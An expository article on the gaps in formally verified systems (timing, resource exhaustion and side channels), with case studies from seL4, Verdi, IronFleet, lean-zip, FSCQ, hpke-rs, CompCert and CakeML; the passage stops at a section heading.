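# What functional models of operating systems, file systems and protocols leave out: timing, resource exhaustion and covert channels

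## What do functional models describe, and what do they leave out?

Programs rarely touch a disk, a network card or another program's memory directly. They ask the operating system to do it through an *interface*, a fixed set of calls, each with its arguments and possible results. Engineers who want to prove that an operating system, a file system or a network protocol behaves correctly start with a *functional model*, which describes its interface mathematically as a set of states, calls, results and state changes. They have now proved a C compiler and a complete operating-system kernel correct against functional models, and proposals for guaranteed safe AI would similarly prove an AI system safe against a formal model of its environment. A functional model usually leaves out how long a call takes, what happens when memory or disk space runs out, and what one program can infer from another's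 use of shared hardware.

### A model of one file write

The vocabulary is easiest to learn on a small case. Lampson (2020), in *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design*, models a file as a sequence of bytes, and a slightly adapted version goes as follows. The *state* of the system is the content of every file. A file f of length n has a byte f(j) at each position j from 0 to n − 1. The call write(f, i, b) puts the byte b at position i. It takes the system in one step, a *transition*, from the old state to a new one in which the file is f′, of length n′:

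- n′ = max(n, i + 1)
- f′(i) = b
- f′(j) = f(j) for every other position j below n
- f′(j) = 0 for every position j from n up to i − 1

Writing to one file leaves every other file unchanged. If file f holds the bytes 7, 7, 7, then write(f, 5, 9) changes its contents to 7, 7, 7, 0, 0, 9.

These equations are the call's *postcondition*, which must hold once the call has finished. Its *precondition*, which must hold beforehand, is that the file exists and the caller may write to it. In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), Hoare combined the two in a notation that programmers now write as {P} Q {R}, which means that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when Q completes. A *specification* consists of the states and all the permitted transitions. A *trace* is one sequence of steps the system could take, such as a write of 9 at position 5 and then a read of position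 5 that returns 9.

Real file-system code does a good deal more for the same call. It fetches the file's index block and the right data block into memory, allocates new blocks if it needs them, changes the byte, and later copies the changed blocks back to disk. To prove such code correct, a verifier defines a function that maps every state of the code to a state of the model. (Byte j of the file is wherever the current copy of its block happens to be, in memory or on the disk.) The verifier then shows that each step of the code either matches a step of the model or changes nothing visible. Fetching a block changes nothing visible; altering the byte matches the write. If this holds for every step from every reachable state, the code *refines* the specification, which means that

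visible traces of the code ⊆ visible traces of the specification.

Because the subset relation is transitive, a verifier can work from specification to code through several intermediate models, then combine the proofs.

Every such proof has a trusted computing base, which is everything the proof assumes to be correct. NIST, the US standards agency, defines the term in its glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* as the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy. For a proof, it also includes the specification and the program that checks the proof.

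The equations for write hold whether the disk takes a tenth of a millisecond or an hour. Lampson recalls that network file systems caused many problems when calls that people had assumed to be fast became very slow or never finished. The model also omits scheduling. It treats a file operation as one indivisible step, but on Windows and Unix other programs can act between the operation's start and end. The equations don't count the memory that holds the fetched blocks or the wear on the disk, although flash storage survives only a limited number of rewrites and changing one byte can mean rewriting a whole block. They also omit effects on other programs. Fetching one program's block may push another program's block out of memory, which makes the second program's next read take longer. The read returns the same byte, but a program with a clock can tell from the delay that something happened.

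### Three kinds of omission

Omissions enter a model in different ways, and the way matters for what a proof is still worth when the omitted thing occurs.

The modeller assumes that some behaviour never happens. In the model, the write call above always succeeds, and a file may grow to any length. No real disk can meet that specification for ever, so anyone who proves real code against it has to assume that space does not run out. If it does run out, the theorem remains true but implies nothing about what the code does next. Hoare's notation assumes that the program terminates successfully, and Hoare listed storage size and an operating system's time limit, along with infinite loops, among the reasons it might not. Hoare thought it was probably better to prove "conditional" correctness and rely on the machine for a warning when it had to abandon a program.

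The model includes other behaviour, but the specification sets no limit on it. Suppose the designer changes the specification of write so that it may either succeed or return an error and leave the file unchanged. The model now covers a full disk, and real code can satisfy it, but so can code that always returns an error. As Lampson points out, code that does nothing satisfies every *safety* specification, which is one that lists only what the code may do. A specification is *nondeterministic* if it allows several outcomes without fixing which one occurs, or when. Refinement lets the implementation choose among those outcomes on any basis, including one that its users would dislike if they knew of it.

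Functional models also leave out behaviour that they have no terms to describe. The states of the write model are the contents of files, so nobody can use the model to state anything about milliseconds or processor caches. A fast implementation and a slow one have the same traces, so every theorem about one also holds for the other. A reader of the proof will therefore find no sign of the omission, neither a failed condition nor a suspiciously broad permission.

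Each kind of omission needs a different repair. Engineers can check an assumption by testing or by inspecting the hardware. They can tighten a loose specification and prove the code again. If the model cannot express a behaviour, they need a new model with more in its state. The same phenomenon can also be classified differently in different models. The full disk was assumed away until the designer added one outcome to one call, after which the model allowed it without limit.

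### Why modellers leave things out on purpose

Logic allows a specification to include time and memory. Hehner (1999), in *Formalization of Time and Space*, does this by adding variables for them. One example is a small recursive program that computes 2 to the power x, with the specification y′ = 2ˣ. Hehner adds a time variable t, increases it by 1 at each recursive call, and proves t′ = t + x, which means that the program makes x recursive calls. A similar variable for space shows that the program needs at most x extra memory locations, one return address per call. The proofs take a few lines of routine algebra, and Hehner remarks that proving an execution time is no harder than proving termination and yields more information.

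A count of recursive calls is valid on every computer, but users want to know how many seconds they will wait. Hehner writes that finding the real execution time unavoidably requires "intimate knowledge of the implementation, both hardware and software". A theorem about time in seconds therefore holds for one program on one machine, and a new processor or compiler version can make it false.

Portability was a motive for abstraction from the start. Hoare's axioms for whole numbers hold on a machine that stops when a sum grows too large, one that sticks at its largest number and one that wraps round to zero, so a proof that uses only those axioms holds on all three. If a program depends on how one machine behaves, the proof fails, and the programmer learns of the dependence before moving the program. Hardware designers also used abstraction for portability. Gene Amdahl and colleagues, in a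 definition that Lampson paraphrases, took a computer's architecture to be whatever a machine-language programmer must understand to write a correct, timing-independent program. Manufacturers could then make processors faster without breaking such programs.

Lampson nonetheless thinks that specifiers use abstraction as an excuse too readily. He finds the phrase "functional spec" vague and thinks it wrongly implies that a system has nothing to describe beyond the results it returns, because latency, failures and resource consumption can all be part of the visible state. Ideally, a specification would also give an approximate expected or worst-case time as a function of lower-level events such as cache misses and network accesses. Lampson concedes that such a guarantee is often only probabilistic, in which case the best option is to monitor the system and report unexpected delays. Leaving these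 properties out is therefore a choice, and for large systems on ordinary hardware it is usually what makes a proof practical.

### seL4's chain of models

The best-documented case is seL4, a *microkernel*. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full hardware privileges, and a microkernel keeps that part as small as possible. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, and its device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. Researchers at the Australian institute NICTA and the University of New South Wales finished proving its functional correctness in 2009. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (2014) describes the stack of models that Klein, Andronick, their colleagues and others had built by then, from security properties down to machine code.

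| Layer | What it describes | What it leaves open or out |
|---|---|---|
| Security properties | Which component may change or learn about which other | Most of what the kernel does |
| Abstract specification | How programs encode arguments, and the effect of each call | Algorithms and scheduling policy |
| Executable specification | Data structures and algorithms, step by step | Exact layout of data in memory |
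| C code | The program as compiled | The instructions the compiler chooses |
| Binary code | Machine instructions, under a formal model of the processor | Duration and the workings of caches |

The researchers linked the middle layers of the stack with two theorems, which they proved by hand in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The first shows that the executable specification refines the abstract one, and the second shows that the C code refines the executable one. Together they imply that the C code refines the abstract specification. A largely automatic tool then compares the C code with the compiled binary, function by function. The analysis of worst-case execution time is separate from these steps and uses its own tool and its own detailed model of the processor.

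The executable specification describes scheduling in more detail than the abstract specification does. In the abstract specification, the scheduler may pick any runnable thread (a thread is one running sequence of instructions) or the idle thread, which does no work. A kernel that always idled would satisfy this definition, so it can't be used to prove that a particular thread will eventually run. Such a proof has to use the executable specification, which replaces the free choice with a search through queues in order of priority.

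The same freedom makes the theorem stronger when it applies to an attacker's behaviour. The kernel's model of user programs lets them change any memory they can access, in any way and at any moment, so the correctness proof covers well-behaved, faulty and malicious programs. Giving the system itself unlimited choice, by contrast, weakens what the proof guarantees.

The researchers wanted an abstract layer because it reduces the effort of later proofs. The functional correctness proof took about 20 person-years. They then proved two security properties in 7.4 person-months: no component can gain authority beyond a set bound, and none can change data without permission. These proofs took less work because the researchers could reason about the short abstract specification and use refinement to extend the results to the code. They estimate that this reduced the effort by at least a factor of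 ten.

### What the seL4 proofs assume

The organisation that looks after the kernel publishes its assumptions. The list in seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* has seven entries.

- **Assembly code.** About 340 lines on Arm processors, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel and for direct access to hardware. The developers assume that these lines are correct.
- **Hardware.** The machine works as the formal model predicts, within its operating conditions, and nobody has tampered with it.
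- **Hardware management.** The kernel handles two things correctly: the caches, and the translation lookaside buffer, a small store of recent translations from the addresses a program uses to physical ones. Handling them has no effect on how the kernel behaves.
- **Boot code.** The proof starts from a kernel already loaded and in a consistent state. That excludes about 1,200 lines.
- **Virtual memory.** The developers proved the conditions under which the kernel's own memory accesses behave normally, but no machine checked that their list of conditions is complete.
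- **Direct memory access.** Some devices can write to memory without going through the processor. The proof requires such devices to be absent or well behaved.
- **Information side channels.** The model of the hardware captures every relevant path along which information can flow. This assumption applies only to the confidentiality proof.

Assumptions about hardware can fail in mundane ways. In seL4's formal model, an interrupt that the kernel has masked, or switched off, does not occur. Klein and colleagues nevertheless saw frequent spurious interrupts on one development board that ran the verified kernel. Under the model, the code that handled these interrupts was dead code and should have been removed. The researchers point out that a small change to the hardware model can let the proof cover them.

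All three kinds of omission occur in one proof's treatment of caches. The developers assume that flushing a cache leaves the C program's memory unchanged. The specifications allow the flushing functions to change their own part of the machine's state arbitrarily, so that the model assumes less about the hardware. Neither specification represents the time a program loses when its data are no longer in the cache.

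That last gap makes the seventh entry unusual, because the developers say plainly that they know the assumption is false. The confidentiality theorem is still mathematically valid, but it rules out leaks only through the channels in the model. In practice, it covers channels through the kernel's stored state but not timing channels. Klein, Murray and colleagues had already observed in an earlier paper, *Provable Security*, that a fairly abstract model of the machine is enough for proving functional correctness, whereas a proof about information flow covers only the effects included in the model. Work on time protection tries to fill this gap by preventing one program's activity from affecting the timing that another observes.

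The seL4 Foundation writes that "assumptions are not limitations or problems". If the list of assumptions is explicit and exhaustive, it argues, people deciding whether to trust a system need to examine only a few small, specific pieces instead of many thousands of lines of code. Most of the assumptions are not permanent. Other groups have verified assembly code and hardware management, and the seL4 team once proved an earlier version of the boot code correct down to an executable specification.

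The kernel's record supports the reply, at least by the developers' own count. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that more than 15 years of testing and use have revealed no functional correctness defects in the verified code. It also reports small defects in every class of unverified code within the verified configurations, including the boot code. An engineer using the list would have known to check these parts.

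But the reply works best for behaviour that has been excluded by assumption. The scheduler's freedom to idle is not an assumption, so it is missing from the list, and a reader finds it only by studying the specification. Ordinary running time is also missing, because the functional correctness theorem does not cover it. The list may well include every condition the theorems depend on, but it does not include every property that a user might want and the theorems do not establish.

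What has been proved also depends on the hardware. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists the full set of proofs, from security down to the binary, for one 32-bit Arm board, but only functional correctness for 64-bit x86 processors, without the optimised path for fast messages. *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (Heiser, 2021) announced the binary proof for the 64-bit version of RISC-V, an open processor design. None of the verified configurations covers the hardware that restricts which memory a device can access, which is the natural defence against a device that breaks the direct-memory-access assumption. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick warns users not to assume that downloading seL4 gives them a verified kernel.

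### The kernel–userland gap

A refinement proof shows that code conforms to a specification. Programmers who write software for seL4 mostly read neither the code nor the specification, and base their expectations on the reference manual, which describes each system call in English. The seL4 Foundation says that a formal proof establishes exactly what its authors have stated, "not necessarily what you mean or what you want".

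After the functional correctness proof was complete, Klein, Murray and colleagues read through the specification to prove that the kernel enforces access rights, and found two places where it did not. In one, a program could turn a read-only right over a thread into a right to write; in the other, a nominally read-only right authorised a change of state. The code correctly implemented the specification in both cases. The designers had stopped thinking about those rights because they no longer used them, but a developer who had not read the specification carefully might have relied on a protection that did not exist. The team simplified the interface, and adapting the proof took less than a person-week.

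*Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes a wider gap of the same sort. Earlier researchers had verified the main message-handling loop of Microkit, a library for building systems on top of seL4. Their proof relied on an assumed precondition and postcondition for each system call in the loop. Nobody had proved that seL4 satisfies them. The kernel's C code matches its abstract specification, but it was still an open question whether that specification matches the manual's account of each call.

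Calls that block make the problem harder. A program calls `seL4_Recv` to receive a signal, and if no signal is ready, the kernel suspends the program until a different one calls `seL4_Signal`. From the caller's side this is a single call, with a state before and a state after. The kernel's model has no such unit, because its transitions are individual entries into the kernel, and a blocking call spans at least three sorts of them:

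1. the `seL4_Recv` that suspends the caller;
2. any finite number of unrelated system calls, interrupts and other events;
3. the `seL4_Signal` from another program that wakes the caller up.

The termination theorem that Klein and colleagues proved does not cover these steps. It guarantees that every kernel call ends and returns to user level, but after a blocking `seL4_Recv` a different program runs next.

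To get a single precondition and postcondition for the whole call, a verifier has to prove new facts about each entry and then compose them. Many of these facts state that the kernel does not change any state that the caller can see and expects to stay the same, however many events intervene. Even the easy case, in which a signal is already waiting, required new and more specific lemmas. Sison found no earlier kernel verification that had attempted this for a call that waits on another process. The Verve project had joined its proofs across a comparable boundary, but only for functions that never block, and CertiKOS had verified a call that waits for input or output, not for another program.

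Sison reports that the proofs are almost complete for some motivating cases and will next cover the other calls that Microkit uses. A finished theorem about `seL4_Recv` will describe the state in which the caller resumes. It will not establish whether the signal comes or how long the caller waits, which depend on the other program and on a scheduler whose policy the abstract specification leaves open.

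## Have these omissions caused failures in verified software?

Several verified systems have crashed or lost data when a resource ran out or an assumption failed. The most systematic evidence comes from *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), which examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers, called replicas, so that the service survives if one fails. IronFleet and Verdi make every replica carry out the same requests in the same order. Chapar guarantees only causal consistency, meaning that a client who sees an effect can also see its cause.

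The researchers spent more than eight months on the search. They read the code and specifications for unstated assumptions, and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others. They also used a *fuzzer*, a tool that automatically tries many unusual inputs or conditions. Theirs imitated awkward but legal behaviour by the network and disk, such as duplicated packets, half-finished writes and unexpected errors.

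*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* reports 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols. Eleven were in the *shim layer*, the code and libraries that connect verified code to the operating system. Two were in specifications, and three were in the tools that run the proofs. Nine of the 11 shim bugs made servers crash or hang. In Chapar, one of the systems studied, the proof assumed a network that neither loses nor repeats messages, but the shim sent messages over UDP, which can do both. A repeated packet could overwrite new data with old, and a single lost packet could keep later updates from ever appearing.

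### A replica that falls behind

Three of the shim bugs, all in Verdi, involved resource limits and began the same way. One server, the leader, keeps a log of requests and passes them to the others, its followers. A follower that has been offline requests everything it missed, and the leader tries to send it all in a single UDP packet. The resulting failure depended on how much the follower had missed.

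After about 200 missed requests, the packet was too big for the buffer in the receiving server's code. The code cut the message short, failed to decode what was left, and crashed. The developers fixed this by enlarging the buffer to hold the contents of the largest possible UDP packet.

After about 2,500 missed requests, the packet was too big for UDP. The shim's programmers had assumed that packets had no size limit, and their code mishandled the error that the operating system returned. The leader then stopped responding to clients, so a recovering replica could disable a healthy one. The developers improved the error handling, but servers still could not send that much data.

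With both fixes in place, Fonseca and colleagues tried a follower that was more than 500,000 requests behind. This time the leader crashed before it had sent anything. To list the missing entries, it ran the function `findGtIndex`, which takes the first entry in the log, calls itself on the rest, and then attaches the entry to the result. Each call takes up space on the *stack*, the region of memory that holds unfinished calls, until the next call finishes. The list was long enough to overflow the stack. The recovering follower could then crash the other servers one after another, bringing down the whole service.

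Of the three bugs, the stack overflow most clearly shows the effect of what the model left out. Programmers had written the faulty buffer and packet code by hand, outside the proof, and could have avoided both bugs by checking the limits of UDP. But `findGtIndex` came from verified source code, which the proof assistant Coq had translated into the programming language OCaml, and the list it was building was correct. In Coq's logic a function relates inputs to outputs and has no stack, so two versions that return the same lists are the same function, even if one needs half a million unfinished calls and the other needs one. Verifying the shim as well would therefore not have exposed the problem.

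The bug was also hard to find and fix. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing toolkit that detected every other shim bug, but not this one. They thought a repair would require reasoning about resource consumption in the verified part of the system. Such reasoning would need something like Hehner's space variable.

Three more of the 16 bugs can also start with an exhausted resource, although the researchers listed them under other headings:

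- A recovering Verdi server took any failure to open its snapshot (a saved copy of its state) to mean that no snapshot existed. If the operating system was short of memory or had too many files open, the server silently answered clients as if their earlier operations had never happened.
- If a Chapar message exceeded the packet limit, the send failed, but the first part of the message stayed in a library's buffer. It could then join up with a later message and corrupt the data on other servers.
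- IronFleet's build tool overlooked the warning that the prover had crashed, which can happen when memory runs out. It then reported that the program had passed verification.

These cases are worse than a crash. In the first two, clients could receive wrong results from a system whose developers had proved its results correct, because the proof depended on an assumption that no longer held. In the third, a shortage of memory on the developer's machine could produce a false report of a proof. Proof tools still have such faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean, a widely used proof assistant and programming language, that let it accept a bogus short proof of the theorem.

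IronFleet had no shim bugs. It had the fewest unverified components of the three systems, and its developers had proved that every message fits into a UDP packet, which required them to limit the size of the data the service could hold. Engineers can therefore include at least some resource limits in a proof if they anticipate them and accept the restriction.

IronFleet's code filtered out repeated requests, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the filter by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and did not regard it as a bug, because their definition of correctness did not include carrying out each request exactly once. They added a comment to the code to make this clear.

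### An AI-written compression library

AI can now write both a program and its proof, which makes it easier to see what a proof covers when cost is less of an obstacle. In February 2026 de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, described how Anthropic's model Claude had converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean with minimal human guidance. The result, lean-zip, passed zlib's existing tests. Its main theorem covers all data smaller than one gibibyte (about 1.07 billion bytes) and every compression level:

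decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

The size condition came from how the AI had constructed the proof, not from a memory limit, and de Moura expected a human engineer to remove it. By June, slides from Lean (2026) gave a version in which the user chooses the maximum size. Neither version requires the computer to have enough memory for the data. The equation also does not require the output to be smaller than the input, so two functions that copied their input would satisfy it.

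*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes how a programmer had a Claude agent attack the library in April. The programmer first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not give up on code it knew to be verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers on six parts of the library for about 19 hours, along with tools that detect memory errors. In 105,823,818 executions, it found no memory errors in the application code.

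It did find two bugs elsewhere. One was in lean-zip's archive parser, which reads the headers of ZIP files. The parser took the file size stated in a header without checking it and tried to reserve that much memory, so an archive with a stated size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The standard `unzip` program checks the stated size against the real file first. Nobody had proved any theorems about the parser.

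The more serious bug was in Lean's *runtime*, the C++ code that supports every running Lean program. When a program asked for an array of nearly the largest size a 64-bit number can express, the runtime's calculation of the memory needed wrapped round to a tiny value. The runtime then reserved only a few bytes, and the program could write past the end of them. Every version of Lean 4 had the bug until the fix recorded in the release notes for 14 April (Lean, 2026). The same request now produces an out-of-memory error instead.

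Neither bug contradicted a theorem. One was in the parser, which the main theorem, about compression and decompression, does not cover. The other was in the runtime, which is part of the trusted computing base of every Lean program.

The clean result for the application code is good evidence that the code is memory-safe, but weaker evidence that the theorems were valuable, partly because ordinary Lean code must either prove that an array access is within bounds or check it during execution. The tools also mainly checked for crashes and memory errors, and a decompressor that returned the wrong bytes might have caused neither. The proofs also didn't cover speed. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a smaller Lean decompressor, inspired by lean-zip, that ran ten times slower than the standard tool, and warns that a seemingly minor change to Lean code can ruin its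 performance.

### A file system that lost saved data

FSCQ is a file system whose developers proved that it preserves data when the computer crashes. In 2018 CrashMonkey, a tool that simulates crashes and checks what survives, ran 300 short tests on it, each consisting of one file operation and any setup it needed. In one test, FSCQ lost data after a program had called `fdatasync`, which is meant to put a file's data on disk before the program continues. The developers acknowledged and patched the bug.

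The fault came from an optimisation in the unverified code that connects FSCQ's Haskell program to C. A functional proof does not address speed, so engineers who need it may optimise code that the proof does not cover. Lecture notes in MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems* mention other bugs in FSCQ's unverified Haskell code, including a call to the wrong one of the functions generated from the verified source. They add that FSCQ's specification of `fdatasync` did not match what some users expected.

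The CrashMonkey paper reports no bug in Yxv6, the other verified file system tested. It reports ten new bugs in btrfs and F2FS, two unverified Linux file systems, but those went through many more tests, including sequences of up to three operations. The counts therefore do not show how much safer the verified systems are.

### A counter that ran out

A counter can also run out of values. RustSec's *Nonce Reuse in HPKE Context* (2026) describes a flaw in hpke-rs, a library for encrypting messages. Each message needs a *nonce*, a value that must never be used twice with the same key, and the library derived it from a 32-bit counter. After 2³² operations (about 4.3 billion), the counter silently returned to zero and the nonces began to repeat, which can let an attacker read or forge messages. The developers replaced the counter with a 64-bit one that no longer wraps round silently.

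hpke-rs comes from Cryspen, a company known for verified cryptography, and the flaw became part of a public dispute in February 2026. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, counts 13 vulnerabilities in hpke-rs and in libcrux, Cryspen's partly verified library. Nine were in unverified code, including the counter. Another of the nine, an error in the order of bytes, caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Kobeissi locates the other four in verified specifications and proofs.

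Cryspen says such bugs should be expected. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) writes that verified projects have repeatedly had bugs in their unverified parts, while large verified components stayed free of them. An older library, HACL*, has 135,000 lines generated from verified code and 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in its specifications, but users more often found bugs in the unverified C. Bhargavan reported that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code.

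Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, replied in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (CE Labs is its name for Cryspen). It had found three errors in libcrux's specification and proof files: a wrong rounding constant, a missing step in the description of encryption, and a lemma that treated 12-bit numbers as if they fit in one bit. In the first two cases, the specification was wrong but the running code was correct. The build system caught none of the errors because by default it accepted the relevant proofs without checking them.

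The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Bhargavan was writing about faults in code, while Symbolic Software found faults in the statements the code was supposed to be checked against. Judging by its post, no one had found a wrong output from libcrux's verified code. But an unchecked proof is no evidence that the code is correct, and Symbolic Software also quotes a status page that listed one of the modules as fully verified. Most of the dispute is therefore about what the proofs cover and how the company described that. The counter is the clear case of resource exhaustion.

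None of these failures was a missed deadline or a timing leak. Bhargavan does acknowledge that timing leaks are possible, because a compiler can turn code written to run in constant time into code whose duration depends on a secret, and Cryspen does not prove that its compiled programs are safe from this.

### Did verification work?

The evidence that verification prevented bugs is strongest for the protocols. Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for protocol bugs in verified systems and found none. In a sample of 555 bug reports filed over one year for four widely used unverified systems, they found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in every system. They attribute the difference to redundancy, since a verified component can violate a proved property only if its code contains a mistake and the specification or the proof tool contains another that hides it. The seL4 developers' own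 record of defects also supports the view that verification prevents bugs.

Users still experienced, or could have experienced, serious failures. People run a replicated service so that it stays available, and one slow replica could take Verdi's service down. The theorem about Verdi stated a safety property, so a stack overflow could not have refuted it. The eight-month search for protocol bugs tested the proofs because it could have found a counterexample. The crashes also refuted no theorem, but this is much weaker evidence for the proofs because these theorems did not cover crashes.

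Nobody yet knows how often such failures occur. Fonseca and colleagues studied three research prototypes and warn against generalising from 16 bugs. They also avoid comparing bug counts with those of unverified systems, which have far more features and users. The lean-zip test covered one library over a weekend, and the FSCQ finding is a single bug.

Some of these bugs would probably not have survived in a product. Verdi's developers found and fixed the 200-request and 2,500-request failures themselves while the study was under way. They had not found the stack overflow, which needed a backlog 200 times larger. Ordinary use tends to expose the low limits first, leaving those that a system reaches only after a long outage or under unusually heavy load.

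## Can a proof rule out running out of memory?

The function that overflowed Verdi's stack came from verified source code, and a verified compiler alone would not have prevented the crash. A compiler's correctness theorem relates the behaviour of the source program to the behaviour of the machine code the compiler produces. Both behaviours are defined in formal models, where memory can be as large as the modeller likes.

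### CompCert's infinite memory

CompCert is a verified compiler for most of the C language. Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, allows a program three kinds of behaviour. It can finish with an exit code, run for ever, or "go wrong" by attempting something undefined. Each behaviour also includes a trace of the program's inputs and outputs. The theorem is roughly this:

if CompCert compiles S to C, and S has a behaviour B that does not go wrong, then C also has behaviour B.

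A program that prints forever should therefore compile to code that prints forever. But this conclusion is about a model of the processor's assembly language in which memory is infinite. The model's memory consists of separate blocks numbered with integers, so it never runs out of blocks. Reading or writing can fail if the address is invalid, but creating a new block always succeeds. If a real program crashes because it runs out of memory, the theorem is still true, because no such run exists in the model.

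Leroy explains that the assumption was hard to remove because of the stack, which holds a *frame* for each unfinished call. Compilation can enlarge these frames. A processor has only a few registers, the storage it can use directly, so the compiler *spills* any variables that do not fit in the registers, storing them in the frame instead. The *heap*, a region from which programs request memory explicitly, does not have this problem because the compiled code makes exactly the same requests and releases as the source.

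Suppose a function has 40 integer variables in use at once. A PowerPC processor has 32 integer registers, so the compiler must keep at least eight variables on the stack. An ARM processor of the kind Leroy tried has 16, so at least 24 must go there. At four bytes each, that adds at least 32 or 96 bytes to the stack for every unfinished call. A compiled program may therefore need more stack than its source indicates. Leroy compares stack use to execution time, which compilation does not naturally preserve either.

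The assumption also affects programmers who prepare for a shortage. C programs request heap memory by calling `malloc`, which returns a null pointer when none is available, and careful programmers check for this. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, point out that CompCert assumes `malloc` never returns null. In theory, a verified optimisation could therefore delete the check as unnecessary, though they know of none in CompCert that does.

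Some operating systems also *over-commit*, which means they grant programs more memory than they can supply. `malloc` then succeeds, but the program may crash later when it tries to use the memory. Monniaux and Boulmé leave this case aside because the operating system has failed to supply memory it granted, and no compiler can repair that.

### Permission to stop early

CakeML, a verified compiler for a functional programming language, takes a different approach. Its source language also has unlimited memory, and whole numbers of any size, but the theorem extends to models of real processors, where both are limited. The compiler adds a verified *garbage collector*, which recovers memory that the program can no longer reach, and a library for large numbers. If these can't find enough room, the program stops with an out-of-memory error. Gómez-Londoño (2023), in *Choreographies and Cost Semantics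 for Reliable Communicating Systems*, gives a theorem of this form:

behaviours of the machine code ⊆ behaviours of the source, with early exits added.

If a source program prints "y" forever, the right-hand side contains that endless run and every run that prints a finite number of ys, possibly none, and then reports that memory has run out. They all satisfy the safety property that the program prints nothing but "y". Only the endless run satisfies the *liveness* property, which requires something to happen, in this case that the program keeps printing. A programmer who has proved both properties of the source can therefore transfer only the safety property to the machine code, because the theorem would hold even if the machine code always reported running out of memory before printing anything.

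CakeML's theorem is more useful than CompCert's when memory runs out, although it looks weaker. It guarantees that any output up to that point is correct and that the program then stops. CompCert's theorem implies nothing about such a run. CakeML's guarantee may be enough for a program that can safely be restarted, but it would not be enough for Verdi, whose users need the servers to keep answering.

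### Proving a stack bound on the source

Engineers often choose a stack size by recording the deepest stack they see in tests and adding a margin. The margin may waste memory, or it may be too small because the tests missed a rare worst case. Leroy suggested computing a bound from the compiled code instead. If the program has no recursion (functions that call themselves, directly or through others) and no calls through function pointers, an analysis can follow every possible chain of calls and add up the sizes of the stack frames. Critical embedded software usually meets both conditions. Leroy left the problem open for other programs.

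Carbonneaux, Hoffmann and colleagues (2014), in *End-to-End Verification of Stack-Space Bounds for C Programs*, showed how to prove the bound on the C source, where proofs are easier. They extended CompCert's traces to include every function call and return as an event. M(f) stands for the size of function f's stack frame. A call to f adds M(f) to a running total and a return from f subtracts it, so the stack space the program needs is the highest total reached in the trace.

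Suppose `main` calls `parse`, which calls `read`. After both have returned, `main` calls `log`. The programmer can prove the following bound without knowing the size of any frame:

M(main) + max(M(parse) + M(read), M(log))

The compiler then supplies the sizes. In one build, they might be 32 bytes for `main`, 48 for `parse`, 24 for `read` and 64 for `log`. In another, the compiler might spill fewer variables, so `parse` needs only 20 bytes.

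| Event | Total in the first build | Total in the second build |
|---|---|---|
| call `main` | 32 | 32 |
| call `parse` | 80 | 52 |
| call `read` | 104 | 76 |
| return from `read` | 80 | 52 |
| return from `parse` | 32 | 32 |
| call `log` | 96 | 96 |
| return from `log` | 32 | 32 |
| return from `main` | 0 | 0 |

The first build needs 104 bytes and the second needs 96. Stack use peaks in `read` in the first build and in `log` in the second, but the proof about the source is the same for both. The compiler's proof must show that translation preserves the relevant properties of the trace, so that the source bound, with the frame sizes filled in, also holds for the machine code.

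For programs without recursive functions, a verified analyser derives the bound on stack space automatically. For recursive ones, a person has to prove the bound, using a version of Hoare's logic that keeps track of quantities. Carbonneaux and colleagues applied the method to CertiKOS, a verified operating-system kernel, and to parts of two collections of test programs. When they ran the compiled programs on Linux, the bounds were close to the stack space used.

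The same arithmetic applies to Verdi, whose function `findGtIndex` makes one unfinished call for each log entry that a follower has missed. If each stack frame took 32 bytes, 500,000 missed entries would need 16 million bytes. This gives a fixed bound only if the number of missed entries is limited, and nothing limited how long a follower could stay offline. To prove a bound, the developers would have had to limit the log's length, as IronFleet's developers restricted their data, or rewrite the function so that its stack use did not depend on the number of entries.

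### Giving CompCert a finite memory

CompCert's memory model still assumes infinite memory even when a program's stack use is bounded. CompCertS, a modified version of the compiler, removes that assumption, though Monniaux and Boulmé note that this required a large extension of CompCert.

Stack-Aware CompCert, presented in *An Abstract Stack Based Approach to Verified Compositional Compilation to Machine Code* (Wang, Wilke and Shao, 2019), adds an explicit record of stack frames and their sizes to the memory model that CompCert's languages share. This made it possible to compare the stack before and after each stage of compilation. Most stages don't change its size.

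*Inlining* is harder because the compiler replaces a call with a copy of the called function's body, so several frames in the source become one in the compiled program. The researchers proved that the stack is never larger after inlining than before. They used a similar argument for *tail calls*. A tail call is the last thing a function does, so the compiler can discard the caller's frame before making the call. Earlier work had often avoided the difficulty by leaving out both optimisations.

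Limiting the stack let the researchers merge its separate blocks into one continuous region, as on a real machine. The resulting compiler, CompCertMC, is still a prototype. It supports only 32-bit x86 processors, and an unverified step produces the final executable file. Compiled programs cannot call external functions, so they cannot use the standard C library. The included examples are small, such as programs that compute Fibonacci numbers and factorials.

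### Measuring the live data

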